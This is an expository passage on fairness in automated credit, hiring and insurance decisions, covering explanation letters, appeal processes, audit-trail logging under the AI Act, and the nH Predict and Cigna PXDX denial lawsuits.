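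Yurrita and colleagues had 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional person whose bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. The researchers varied whether Kim got an explanation, whether an employee oversaw the system, and whether Kim could contest the result. Participants then rated the information and the process.

Explanations made the information seem fairer, and accounted for about 22% of the variation in those ratings that the other factors didn't explain. The chance to contest the decision made the process seem fairer, and accounted for 14% of the equivalent variation in ratings of the process. Human oversight had no detectable effect, and the data were about seven times more likely if it had no effect than if it had one. These results didn't depend on whether Kim wanted a house or a holiday. People's overall judgement of fairness was more closely tied to their view of the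 process than to their view of the information, so a lender that only improves its letters may be working on the less important part.

People rated Kim's ability to express a view negatively even when Kim had the right to contest the decision. On a scale from −3 to 3, their rating was −1.84 without that right and −0.81 or −0.65 with it, depending on the kind of review.

The result on oversight is surprising, because 75 of the 267 asked for more human involvement in their written comments. The explanation may lie in how little the employee did. She looked at a case only if the system's confidence was low. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, compared several degrees of involvement. They asked 1,598 people in the United States to rate procedures for sending out police patrols, admitting pupils to a school and placing refugees. The ratings ran from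 1 to 7:

| Who decides | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Official who always makes their own analysis and also uses an algorithm | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Official alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Official who usually relies on the algorithm | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People preferred an official who used an algorithm but always did their own analysis. An official who usually followed the algorithm scored only 0.2 points higher than the algorithm alone. An experiment the size of Yurrita and colleagues' could easily miss such a difference, so the two results are compatible. People preferred the first procedure partly because they believed it was more accurate, but their dislike of the algorithm alone did not seem to come from doubts about its accuracy.

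The participants judged descriptions of procedures without knowing how any case had ended. A lender could get the higher rating by claiming that its officers analyse every file themselves, and people who only read the claim can't check it.

### How much the outcome matters

Kim's refusal had no consequences for the participants. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, came somewhat closer to studying a decision about the participants themselves. They told 929 people in Germany that an AI would allocate tasks at work, working-time models, garden plots and kindergarten places among them and 40 others. Each person stated their preferences and got what they wanted in two of the four cases.

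The outcome of the decision predicted perceived fairness, trust and acceptance better than anything else the researchers tested. People who got what they wanted considered both the result and the procedure fairer, although the AI worked the same way for everyone. People also judged the AI more favourably when they saw the task as mechanical rather than human.

How much the researchers revealed about the AI made no overall difference. They had expected a short explanation to do better than none or a very technical one, especially after a bad outcome, but found strong evidence against both ideas. The short explanation resembled the bad notice. It listed the factors and said that the AI had weighed them against the available places, but it didn't say why the person had missed out, and people read it before they learned the result. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect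 of giving specific reasons after a refusal. It also concerned a garden plot, which matters less than a loan.

*Who Made That Decision and Why* (2024) describes a 2022 study by Shulner-Tal and colleagues in which explanations affected perceived fairness after a good outcome but hardly did after a bad one. They helped people understand the result in both cases. If that holds for lending, explaining a refusal may do little to make it seem fairer to the applicant. The explanation may still help the applicant find a mistake in their file, a benefit the lender would miss if it judged its letters only by fairness ratings.

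In the paper's own experiment, on a hiring decision, people considered an AI's decisions less fair than a human's. Some explanations narrowed the gap, including those that described similar cases. That style did worst in Binns and colleagues' study, so no style seems to work best in every setting.

### When an explanation makes an unfair system look fair

A truthful refusal letter can hide unfair treatment. Suppose a lender's model deducts 90 points for a missed payment from women and 50 from men. A woman refused a loan with a score of 510 would get a letter saying, truthfully, that she would have scored 600 without the missed payment. The reason sounds acceptable, and she couldn't learn from the letter that a man with the same file would have scored 550 and got the loan.

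The lender can also choose which true explanation to give. If either a clean payment record or a different postcode would have led to approval, it can mention the payment record and leave out the postcode. Statistics about groups might reveal more, but only if they include a comparison between groups. In one of their explanations, Binns and colleagues gave the percentage of female drivers who qualified for the cheapest insurance (29%) but not the percentage of male drivers.

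Schoeffer and Kuehl (2021), in *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions*, therefore argue that an explanation should raise perceived fairness only if the system is fair, and lower it if the system is unfair. Researchers shouldn't count it as a success when an explanation merely improves people's opinion of a system. To test whether explanations meet this standard, they proposed training two lending models on 480 real home loan applications. One would approve men and women at equal rates, and the other would decide mainly by gender. Participants would see refusals from one of the two models, with one of Binns and colleagues' four styles of explanation or with none.

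Suppose the invented lender ran such a test on two letters and got these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Fair model | Unfair model |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Letter A | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Letter B | 4.5 | 3.0 |

Letter A gets the higher rating in both columns, so an ordinary satisfaction survey would favour it. But it makes both models look better by the same amount. People who read letter B can tell the models apart, so only letter B passes the test. A lender with an unfair model would have a commercial reason to send letter A.

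The test needs a definition of a fair model, and people disagree about what is fair. One standard is equal approval rates for men and women. Someone who thinks only the risk of default should count may reject that standard, and would then be right, by their own standard, to rate the "fair" model low. Schoeffer and Kuehl planned to check whether participants shared the standard used in the test, and to repeat the test with other standards. Their paper is a proposal and reports no results.

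The experiments by Yurrita and colleagues and by Esch and colleagues came later but didn't compare a fair system with an unfair one, so they can't show whether the higher ratings were deserved. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl came closer to testing this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024). Their participants guessed people's occupations from short biographies with an AI's help. Explanations changed how fair participants thought the AI was, and those who thought it fairer followed it more, but the explanations didn't help them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Participants overrode the AI more often when an explanation highlighted words that revealed gender, and went along with mistakes that matched gender stereotypes when it highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job. These participants made the decisions and were not affected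 by them, but an applicant who reads a list of relevant-sounding reasons has even less to compare it with.

Applicants can spot a wrong fact about themselves, although, like loan officers, they can't tell from a single case that a model treats women worse. A lender can test whether its letters help applicants spot such errors. It could give volunteers an invented life history and a refusal letter, and half the letters would cite a missed payment that, according to the history, the person made on time. If the letter worked well, most volunteers who got the false record would object and name the payment, while few of the others would object. If both groups were equally satisfied, the lender would know that its letter reassured people without helping them spot errors.

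## Giving the affected person an appeal

An appeal lets a refused applicant who spots a false record in her letter show her proof to someone at the lender who can change the decision. It helps only if she knows about it and uses it. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of American public health insurance for older people, patients appealed fewer than 12% of refusals in 2023, but insurers reversed over 80% of the refusals that patients appealed. An institution can therefore run a good appeal process and still leave most of its mistakes uncorrected.

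### What the law requires

Article 22(3) of the GDPR contains the best-known right to contest an automated decision. It sets no deadline and doesn't specify who should review the decision or what evidence they must consider. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) report that guidance on Article 22(3) points to a review inside the organisation that made the decision. They quote the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who doubts that a company whose interests differ from its users' will give them a fair hearing.

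Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when a lender's officers actually make the decisions, and Article 86 of the AI Act entitles a refused applicant only to an explanation. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 closes much of this gap for consumer loans from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask a person at the lender to explain the assessment, listen to her view, and review both the assessment and the decision. The invented applicant could therefore demand a review of the refusal of her €8,000 loan, even though Maria Weber made the final decision.

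In 2024, the US state of Colorado passed a broad AI law that included a right to appeal. It covered important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. The law required organisations to let people correct wrong data and appeal an unfavourable decision, with human review if technically feasible. Organisations didn't have to offer an appeal if it was against the person's interest, for example because the delay could endanger their life. In 2025, the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, amid pressure to rewrite it. The 2024 text is therefore useful mainly as an example of how a state might design an appeal, and may not reflect what companies in Colorado must do today.

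### What people may challenge

In 2019, the Australian government proposed ethical principles for AI, including that people should be able to challenge "the use or output of the algorithm". Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 of the responses to the proposal, which came from companies, universities, public bodies, community groups and individuals. The respondents weren't a sample of the public, and the people most exposed to automated decisions were largely missing. But many of the organisations may have to run appeals themselves, and they disagreed about what an appeal should cover. Many wanted it to cover more than the principle did, including the training data, the decision rules, effects on whole groups, and the role of any human decision-maker.

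At the invented lender, the easiest appeals to settle are about facts, such as whether the applicant missed a payment. Another applicant might accept the record but argue it is misleading because she missed the payment while in hospital. The reviewer has to judge how much the hospital stay matters, since the model has no input for it. An applicant who says nobody should lose points for moving house is challenging the lender's policy, which a reviewer who handles one file at a time usually can't change.

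An appeals process can be too narrow to address complaints about the method, as happened with England's school exam grades in 2020. Schools couldn't hold exams because of Covid-19, so the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that combined teachers' rankings of their pupils with each school's past results. It lowered about 39% of the grades teachers had proposed for A-levels, the exams that decide university places. According to Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the ‘decisions’?* (2021), one of the main criticisms was that students had no way to appeal. Schools could appeal for them, but only on narrow grounds such as wrong data.

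For an outstanding pupil at a school where nobody had earned a top grade for years, Ofqual could have confirmed that her ranking and the school's past results were correct and that the program had run properly, and her grade would still have been wrong. To correct it, she had to challenge the use of her school's history to grade her, and a successful challenge would have reopened thousands of other grades. After protests, the authorities dropped the algorithm and went back to the teachers' assessments.

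People also need information before they can challenge a score. Teachers in Houston sued in 2014 over a computer-generated performance score that their school district used in dismissals. The company behind the score treated its equations and source code as trade secrets, so the teachers couldn't work out how it had calculated their results. They argued that this violated their right to due process. A federal judge let that claim go to trial in 2017, and the district then settled.

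An appeal is different from advice on how to succeed next time, which computer scientists call recourse. For example, a lender might tell a refused applicant, "The missed payment will stop counting in March 2028." That is useful if the refusal was correct, but if the lender made a mistake, she shouldn't have to wait. A lender that answers every complaint with such advice gives no appeal to applicants who may need one.

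Individual appeals are unlikely to correct a model that treats women more harshly than men, because nobody can see the difference in a single file. Some respondents in Australia therefore wanted to allow class actions, or to let lawyers and public bodies appeal on people's behalf. The accounting firm KPMG argued that organisations should look for harm themselves, so that the burden doesn't rest only on victims.

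### Who reviews, and with what evidence

The quickest reviewer is someone else at the lender, who has the file and can grant the loan the same day. But this reviewer has the same employer as the officer who refused it, and perhaps the same targets. An outside reviewer, such as an ombudsman or a court, is more independent but slower. Respondents in Australia warned that courts are expensive and legal aid is overstretched. The software company Adobe said that internal reviews could burden small businesses. The Law Council of Australia proposed that private companies offer an internal review first, and that anyone still dissatisfied could go to an independent regulator.

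Most respondents who discussed the procedure wanted a human reviewer and a process similar to existing reviews of human decisions. Two academics, Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, wanted a human review even if a human had made the first decision. This is sensible when that person may simply have followed the score. National Australia Bank objected that a human who remakes a decision can introduce bias, and that another reviewer might decide differently. The invented lender could measure how often reviewers differ by giving some appeals to two reviewers who don't know each other's decisions. If they often disagree, an applicant's success depends partly on who reviews her appeal.

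A reviewer who sees only the original file and score will probably reach the same decision as the first officer. The applicant should therefore be able to submit documents and explain them, and the reviewer should have the authority to correct the record and run the model again. For the invented applicant, removing the missed payment recorded in error is enough to get the loan. If she cites her hospital stay instead, the reviewer has to decide without a new score and should record the reasons for the decision.

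### Deadlines and what happens in the meantime

Before anyone can appeal, they have to know that there was a decision, that they can challenge it, and how. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's moderation. Many got no instructions on how to appeal, and some complained that the platform never replied. The invented lender could avoid this with a few lines at the end of its refusal letter:

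> If you think this decision is wrong, reply to this letter by 30 November. You can explain your reasons and send documents. Someone who did not handle your application will review it and answer within ten working days. Until then, we will hold the interest rate from our original offer.

Appeal procedures easily overlook how long a decision should take. An applicant who wins a loan appeal after three months may have already lost the flat she wanted to furnish, or borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. But a one-day deadline would leave the reviewer no time to call the bank. The lender could answer simple factual appeals within days and allow longer for the rest.

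Delay does more harm when a decision takes away something a person already has. If a benefit office decides to stop a family's payments because of a score, it can stop them immediately or keep paying until the appeal ends. If it stops them immediately, the family could be evicted before winning the appeal, and back payments wouldn't undo that. Continuing to pay costs the office money whenever the original decision was right, and if it then demands that money back, families with good cases may be too afraid to appeal.

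### What people want from a review

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues had people choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision, and they preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part, and a quick result. They thought a human review in which they could participate was the fairest, partly because it seemed most likely to end in their favour. Rejected borrowers in this experiment gave more weight to the type and speed of the review than to who conducted it, according to *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026). A lender that advertises a human reviewer but takes three months and accepts no new evidence would neglect what mattered more to these borrowers.

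In a later online study, *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) looked at why people prefer human reviewers. They proposed that people expect to influence a human more easily than an algorithm. Consistent with this, participants with a stronger desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. Participants valued contact with the reviewer because it let them influence the reviewer and make sure the reviewer understood them.

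A reviewer who listens to an appeal may learn that the bank made a mistake, but may also give in to an applicant who argues well but has no case. Someone with the same facts who writes poorly or has little time would then do worse. The bank can reduce this risk by offering help with appeals and by asking reviewers to name the fact that changed their minds.

### Job seekers choosing between hiring systems

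In a preprint, Wang and colleagues tested how much job applicants value an appeal compared with other features of an AI hiring system. They ran a conjoint experiment, a market research method in which people choose between complete products whose features vary at random. Researchers use these choices to work out how much each feature matters. Asking people directly whether they want an appeal, an explanation and an audit would be less informative, because most would say yes to everything.

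The 1,919 participants were job seekers in the United States, and about three quarters said an AI had evaluated them before. Each saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the one in each pair they would rather be judged by. In one pair, the AI decided alone in System A, which wrongly rejected about 10% of qualified applicants. In System B, a human decided after seeing the AI's suggestion and applicants got a meaningful explanation, but the system wrongly rejected about 30%. Both systems let applicants ask for a human evaluation from the start (an opt-out) and for a human re-review after a rejection (an appeal). Neither had an independent bias audit.

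One such choice says little, because the systems differ in three ways. But the participants judged 30,704 system descriptions in all, and chance decided which features each one had. Systems with an appeal were therefore about as good in every other respect, on average, as systems without one. The researchers could isolate the value of an appeal by comparing how often people chose each kind:

effect of an appeal = 57.9% (chosen when it had one) − 42.3% (chosen when it had none) = 15.6 percentage points

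They calculated the other effects in the same way, using a regression:

| Change to the system | Increase in how often people chose it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides, with the AI suggesting or screening | 27.2 |
| Appeal to a human | 15.6 |
| Opt-out | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

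Putting a human in charge had about as large an effect as cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds, and the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. The effect of offering an appeal was more than half as large. These figures are averages, so 15.6 points for an appeal doesn't mean that 15.6% of people want one. The same average could come from a few people who care a lot or many who care slightly.

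The bias audit came last among job seekers, although New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires one. The law also requires employers to tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but Wang and colleagues point out that the city's rules don't require employers to provide one. The audit's low rank shows only that job seekers prefer measures they can use, and an audit may still protect them from discrimination they could never discover themselves.

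### Whether people value an appeal only because it corrects mistakes

One explanation for these preferences is that people want an appeal only to correct mistakes. If so, they should want it more when the system makes more mistakes. Out of 100 qualified applicants, a system with a 10% error rate wrongly rejects 10, and one with a 30% error rate wrongly rejects 30. An appeal that reverses half of these wrongful rejections would help 5 people in the first case and 15 in the second. The other explanation is that an appeal also shows applicants that the employer takes them seriously, which would matter at any error rate.

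Wang and colleagues compared the two by calculating

change in the value of an appeal = its effect at 30% wrongful rejections − its effect at 10%

The value of an appeal changed by 0.1 percentage points (90% confidence interval −2.0 to +2.2), whereas it would have tripled if it had grown in proportion to the number of mistakes. The interval is well within the 5 points either way that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The changes in the value of the opt-out and the audit also stayed within that limit.

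This is good evidence against the simple repair-service explanation, but it doesn't prove that people value an appeal for the respect it shows. Participants learned that an appeal was available, but not how well it worked. They may have suspected that an employer with many wrongful rejections would also handle appeals badly, which would cancel out the greater need for one. They may also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system made fewer errors than stated. A 10% error rate still leaves many mistakes to correct, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would want an appeal against a perfect system.

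The task may also have hidden the fact that an appeal becomes more useful as errors increase, because someone comparing two lists of six features can just count the good points on each side. A person who chose this way would produce the same flat result even if they wanted the appeal only to correct mistakes.

The participants also hadn't just lost a job because of one of these systems. The appeal took them no time or effort, and they didn't have to wait for an answer. Wang and colleagues cite older research in which procedures mattered most to people who got a bad outcome, so rejected applicants might value an appeal more than these participants did. But they might value it less if they filled in a long form and heard nothing back.

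People dealing with a tax office can't go elsewhere, as job seekers can. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports a survey experiment in the United Kingdom about AI in tax administration, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions that stressed efficiency increased trust in government but reduced people's sense of control. When a description highlighted a risk, such as the lack of any way to challenge the AI's decisions, both fell sharply. The experiment tested how people react to hearing that there is no appeal, so it doesn't show how much trust a government would regain by offering one.

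### Why human involvement mattered so much here

The human's role may explain why human involvement had a large effect in the hiring experiment, while human oversight made no detectable difference to perceived fairness in the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues. The description in the hiring experiment said "human decides", whereas the employee in the loan experiment only looked at cases where the AI was unsure.

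A newer experiment from Delft suggests that this difference in roles matters. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, first interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes to tourists, then asked 223 others to judge a city's system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. In half the descriptions, an AI assessed each reported home and sent a warning letter on its own. In the others, the AI flagged homes, and a civil servant evaluated its result and decided whether to send the letter.

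With the civil servant, people rated the decision-maker as more competent, better intentioned and more honest, and the process as about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. The gain in fairness seemed to come from the higher ratings for competence and honesty. Ratings of good intentions were still below the midpoint of a scale from −3 to 3, averaging −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without. Whether the AI used fixed rules or probabilities made no clear difference on its own, and neither did whether its data came from public registers or cameras.

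The experiment varied who made the original decision, so it offers only indirect evidence about who should hear an appeal. If people judge reviewers in the same way, the hypothetical lender should say that the reviewer assesses the case and makes the decision, provided this is true. A reviewer who only checks that the model ran properly is closer to the employee whose oversight had no effect.

The way researchers ask the question probably matters too. Wang and colleagues showed participants two systems side by side and made them choose one, which draws attention to any difference. Participants in the loan experiment saw one system and rated its fairness. The Delft researchers mention an earlier experiment by Nagtegaal in which people preferred one kind of decision-maker to another for complex tasks only when they saw both together. But side-by-side comparison can't be the whole explanation,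 because each participant in the Delft experiment also saw just one system.

Job seekers may also not have thought hard about what the human would do. They liked a human who decided after the AI had screened applicants almost as much as one who decided after seeing the AI's suggestion (gains of 25.7 and 28.7 percentage points over the AI alone). But under screening, no human sees the people the AI rejects, so the AI has effectively decided their cases alone. If participants had noticed this, their preference for the human who sees the AI's suggestion should have grown as wrongful rejections increased, but it hardly changed. An employer could therefore attract applicants by saying that a human decides, even if a machine rejects most of them, and those rejected applicants would need an appeal most.

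### Why the success rate of appeals misleads

After overrides, the invented lender refuses 230 of its 1,000 applicants. Of these, 97 would have repaid. Thirty people appeal, including 20 of the 97. The reviewers grant loans to 16 of those 20, and to 2 of the other 10 appellants, who would default.

The reviewers have overturned 18 of the 30 refusals that people appealed, or 60%. Only 42% of all refusals are wrong (97 of 230), and the overturn rate is higher because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The high rate also doesn't mean that the appeals work well, since they have corrected only 16 of the 97 mistakes. The reviewers missed 4, and the other 77 people never appealed.

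The overturn rate can even fall as appeals become more useful. Suppose the reviewers always recognise 80% of the wrong refusals they see and mistakenly reverse 20% of the right ones, and the lender changes only how easy it is to appeal:

| | Hard to appeal | As now | Easy to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who appeal | 5 | 30 | 100 |
| – of whom would repay | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| Loans granted to people who would repay | 4 | 16 | 48 |
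| Loans granted to people who would default | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Overturn rate | 80% | 60% | 56% |
| Share of the 97 mistakes corrected | 4% | 16% | 49% |
| Gain for the lender, before staff costs | €2,000 | €4,000 | €8,000 |

When appealing is hard, only people with very strong cases bother, so the overturn rate is high but almost no mistakes get corrected. When appealing is easy, more people with weak cases appeal too, so the overturn rate falls even though the lender corrects twelve times as many mistakes. A regulator that demanded a low overturn rate could also get one from reviewers who reject every appeal and so correct no mistakes.

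In reality, the lender doesn't know the number 97, but it can estimate it by giving its reviewers a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. If the reviewers are as accurate on these files as on appeals, they would want to reverse about 22 out of 50, and the lender would know that many people who don't appeal have a good case. The estimate would be rough, since reviewers make mistakes and these applicants haven't sent any new evidence.

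Lending to all 22 would lose the lender roughly €4,600, because about 15 would repay and 6 or 7 would default. Appeals are more profitable because applicants often know whether the lender has its facts wrong, and those who know of an error are more likely to appeal. The lender would do better to invite the applicants who did not appeal to check the facts in their letters, and to ask them whether they knew they could appeal.

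### Denials in Medicare Advantage

American health insurance shows the same pattern on a much larger scale. Insurers in Medicare Advantage often require doctors to get approval before a treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) that insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials.

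Multiplying the two percentages shows that insurers reversed 9.6% of all denials. Nobody can tell from these figures how many of the other denials were wrong. If the unappealed denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones, insurers would have wrongly denied more than two million further requests, but people with weaker cases may have been less likely to appeal. Insurers also reversed some denials because a doctor sent in a missing document, so the first decision may have been reasonable given the information they had. KFF counted all denials, including many that may not have involved AI, so the figures can't be used to measure any algorithm's accuracy.

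The families of two patients who had died made much stronger claims about one such program when they sued UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, in November 2023. The program, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. The families allege that UnitedHealth used the program's estimates to cut off payment for care that the patients' doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth denies using the program to decide on coverage and says it serves as a guide to the care a patient may need.

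The complaint's widely known 90% error rate for the program is an overturn rate, based on the claim that over 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, then out of 10,000 denials, patients appealed about 20 and won about 18. The figures don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. The families allege that UnitedHealth relied on patients' failure to appeal, which would be serious even if the program's true error rate were far below 90%.

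In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families continue with claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts with patients, which promised that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a claim, so the ruling didn't establish how UnitedHealth used nH Predict or how often the program was wrong.

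## Keeping a record that others can check

When the invented applicant appeals, the reviewer needs to know what Maria Weber saw when she refused the loan. An audit trail is a stored record that lets someone who wasn't there reconstruct the decision. Without one, the reviewer can only decide the case afresh, and the lender can't find out whether its officers check the score. But a record does little good if only the institution can read it. The American insurer Cigna kept monthly figures on how fast its doctors denied claims, and the public learned of them only because journalists saw internal documents.

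### From the inputs to the result of the appeal

Computer systems usually log their own activity, such as inputs, outputs and errors. To reconstruct a decision, the lender also needs a record of what people did. It should save the inputs as they were on the day of the decision, because the bank may correct them later, and the cutoff, because the lender may change it. If the lender buys the score from a credit bureau, its own log may contain only that score. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) therefore proposes recording which systems contributed to a decision and how the organisation combined their results.

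Here is a complete record for the invented applicant. Her file was in the sample that the lender asks officers to decide on before they see the score.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood | Missed credit card payment in March 2026, account opened in August 2025 (both from the bank, received 30 October); income of €2,900 a month (payslips) | Applicant: is any of this wrong? |
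| Model version | 4.2 | Auditor: which model do I run to check the score? |
| Score and cutoff | 510 and 550 | Applicant: how far was I from approval? |
| Explanation as shown | Average 600, missed payment −80, short account history −25, income +15 | Auditor: what did the officer see? |
| First decision | Approve | Auditor: did the score change her mind? |
| Final decision | Refuse (Maria Weber, 2 November) | Applicant: who decided? |
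| Reason | "Missed payment is too recent" | Weber: why did I refuse? |
| Time and documents | 4 minutes; opened the payslips, not the payment record | Auditor: did she check the main reason? |
| Notice | Copy of the letter of 3 November | Auditor: does the letter match the file? |
| Appeal | 12 November, with a letter in which the bank admits its mistake | Reviewer: what is new? |
| Result | 20 November: Jonas Brandt removed the missed payment, ran version 4.2 again, got 600 points and granted the loan | Weber: what did I miss? |

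Weber would have granted the loan on her own judgement. She changed her mind after seeing the score and never opened the payment record, although the explanation gave the missed payment as the main reason. The letter told the applicant that Weber had checked the file, which an auditor could now call misleading. A single file like this may only mean that Weber was busy that afternoon. If she nearly always abandons her first decision when it conflicts with the score, and does so without opening the documents, the lender should talk to her.

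### Why the lender has to store the explanation

If the lender keeps only the inputs and the model, and generates the explanation again when someone asks, the new explanation could differ from the one Weber saw, even if nobody has done anything wrong.

A feature attribution compares the applicant with other applicants, and those change. When Weber decided, one applicant in nine had a missed payment. Suppose that two years later it is one in five, and the auditor's program draws on the recent applicants. The average score falls from 600 to 592, because more people lose points for missed payments. The missed payment now costs the applicant only 72 points relative to the average, instead of 80:

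592 − 72 − 25 + 15 = 510

The model, her data and her score are unchanged, but the explanation is different. An auditor who gets −72 might wrongly suspect the lender of tampering with the −80 in its files.

Programs that sample the possible orders of the inputs also produce slightly different figures on each run, unless the lender stores the settings of the random number generator. A language model may give different reasons if it is asked to write the letter again. The counterfactual statement that she would have scored 600 without the missed payment is more stable because it depends only on the scoring model and her data, but it may also change once the lender replaces version 4.2.

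### Logs under the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system once it is in use. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For a credit score, it doesn't expressly require the log to include the officer's name, her first decision or her reasons.

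Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system, for any logs they control, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months won't always be enough. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must instead keep the logs with the documents that financial services law requires. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) confirms that the December 2027 start date for credit scoring applies to all three articles.

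Six months is a short time in which to judge whether decisions were good. Few of the loans the invented lender grants in November will have defaulted by May. An employer that deletes its logs after six months also can't answer a rejected applicant who learns a year later that the tool may have discriminated against her.

Lawyers and engineers disagree about how much human action Article 12 covers. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI work together on high-risk decisions, a log of inputs, outputs and errors doesn't conform to the article. It argues that logs should also record moments of oversight, changes in who has authority, and who made the final decision. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) claims more cautiously that a bare log may satisfy part of Article 12 but still fail to show that anyone could exercise the oversight Article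 14 requires. This fits the text better, since Article 12 names human verifiers only for biometric systems. Both views lead to much the same practical advice. A lender that wants to prove oversight needs more than the log, and more than an organisational chart, which the privacy professionals' association IAPP says companies often offer as evidence. IAPP would expect to see a named reviewer, her authority and what triggers her intervention.

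The human part of the record also seems harder to build. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that added logging to its AI product in about 32 person-hours. Its developers could then trace what the software had done, but they could see only which customer organisation had used it, not which person. Identifying the person would have required changes to the company's login and logging systems and might have raised data privacy concerns.

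### Patterns across many files

Officers at the invented lender override 7% of recommendations. An officer who has not overridden the score in 30 files may just have had no reason to, because someone with the usual override rate would have such a run about 11% of the time (0.93³⁰). The chance of no overrides in 200 similar files is about one in two million. After a run that long, the lender should check whether she gets unusually easy files and, if not, whether she reads them.

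The lender can also compare how often officers override the score for different groups. Suppose the score recommended refusing 120 men and 120 women, and officers approved 28 of the men and 12 of the women anyway. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, and the stored reasons can help explain it. If most of the 28 overrides corrected false records, the men's files may have contained more errors. If officers mostly cited a "good impression", they may be favouring men. The lender has to know each applicant's sex to make this comparison, though it might otherwise prefer not to store that information.

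### Cigna's batch denials

The best-known case of impossibly short review times involves Cigna's PXDX system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), which uses a list rather than a score. It compares each medical claim with the tests and treatments that the company accepts for the patient's illness. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that company doctors signed the resulting denials in batches without opening patients' files. According to internal documents, they denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

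One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. Spending one minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours, a year's work for a full-time employee. Cigna could have seen this from the scorecard it sent its doctors every month, which showed how quickly they had cleared these cases. But the scorecard measured output, so Cigna may have taken figures that would have alarmed an auditor as a sign of good performance.

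Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It also pointed out that patients had already received the care, so the denials affected only who paid. In a later motion to dismiss a lawsuit, Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

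That lawsuit is ongoing in California. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the patients accuse Cigna of using PXDX to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". On 31 March 2025, the judge let part of the case continue, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Under the health plans, a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, because they used the system. The judge rejected the argument that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits and did not yet rule on whether the accusations were true.

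He also dismissed the claims of three patients because, according to Cigna, PXDX hadn't processed their cases. If each denial letter had named the process used, they would have learned this before they sued. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. It also denied sending a June 2016 letter that one patient says he received. A complete archive of letters could help settle that dispute.

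By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, both sides asked the judge to give the patients until 29 October 2026 to seek approval to sue on behalf of a larger group. A parallel case is under way in Connecticut. The lawyers may eventually establish how the doctors worked, but that would come several years after the denials and cost far more than anyone would spend to dispute a $350 blood test.

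### Whether being checked makes people more careful

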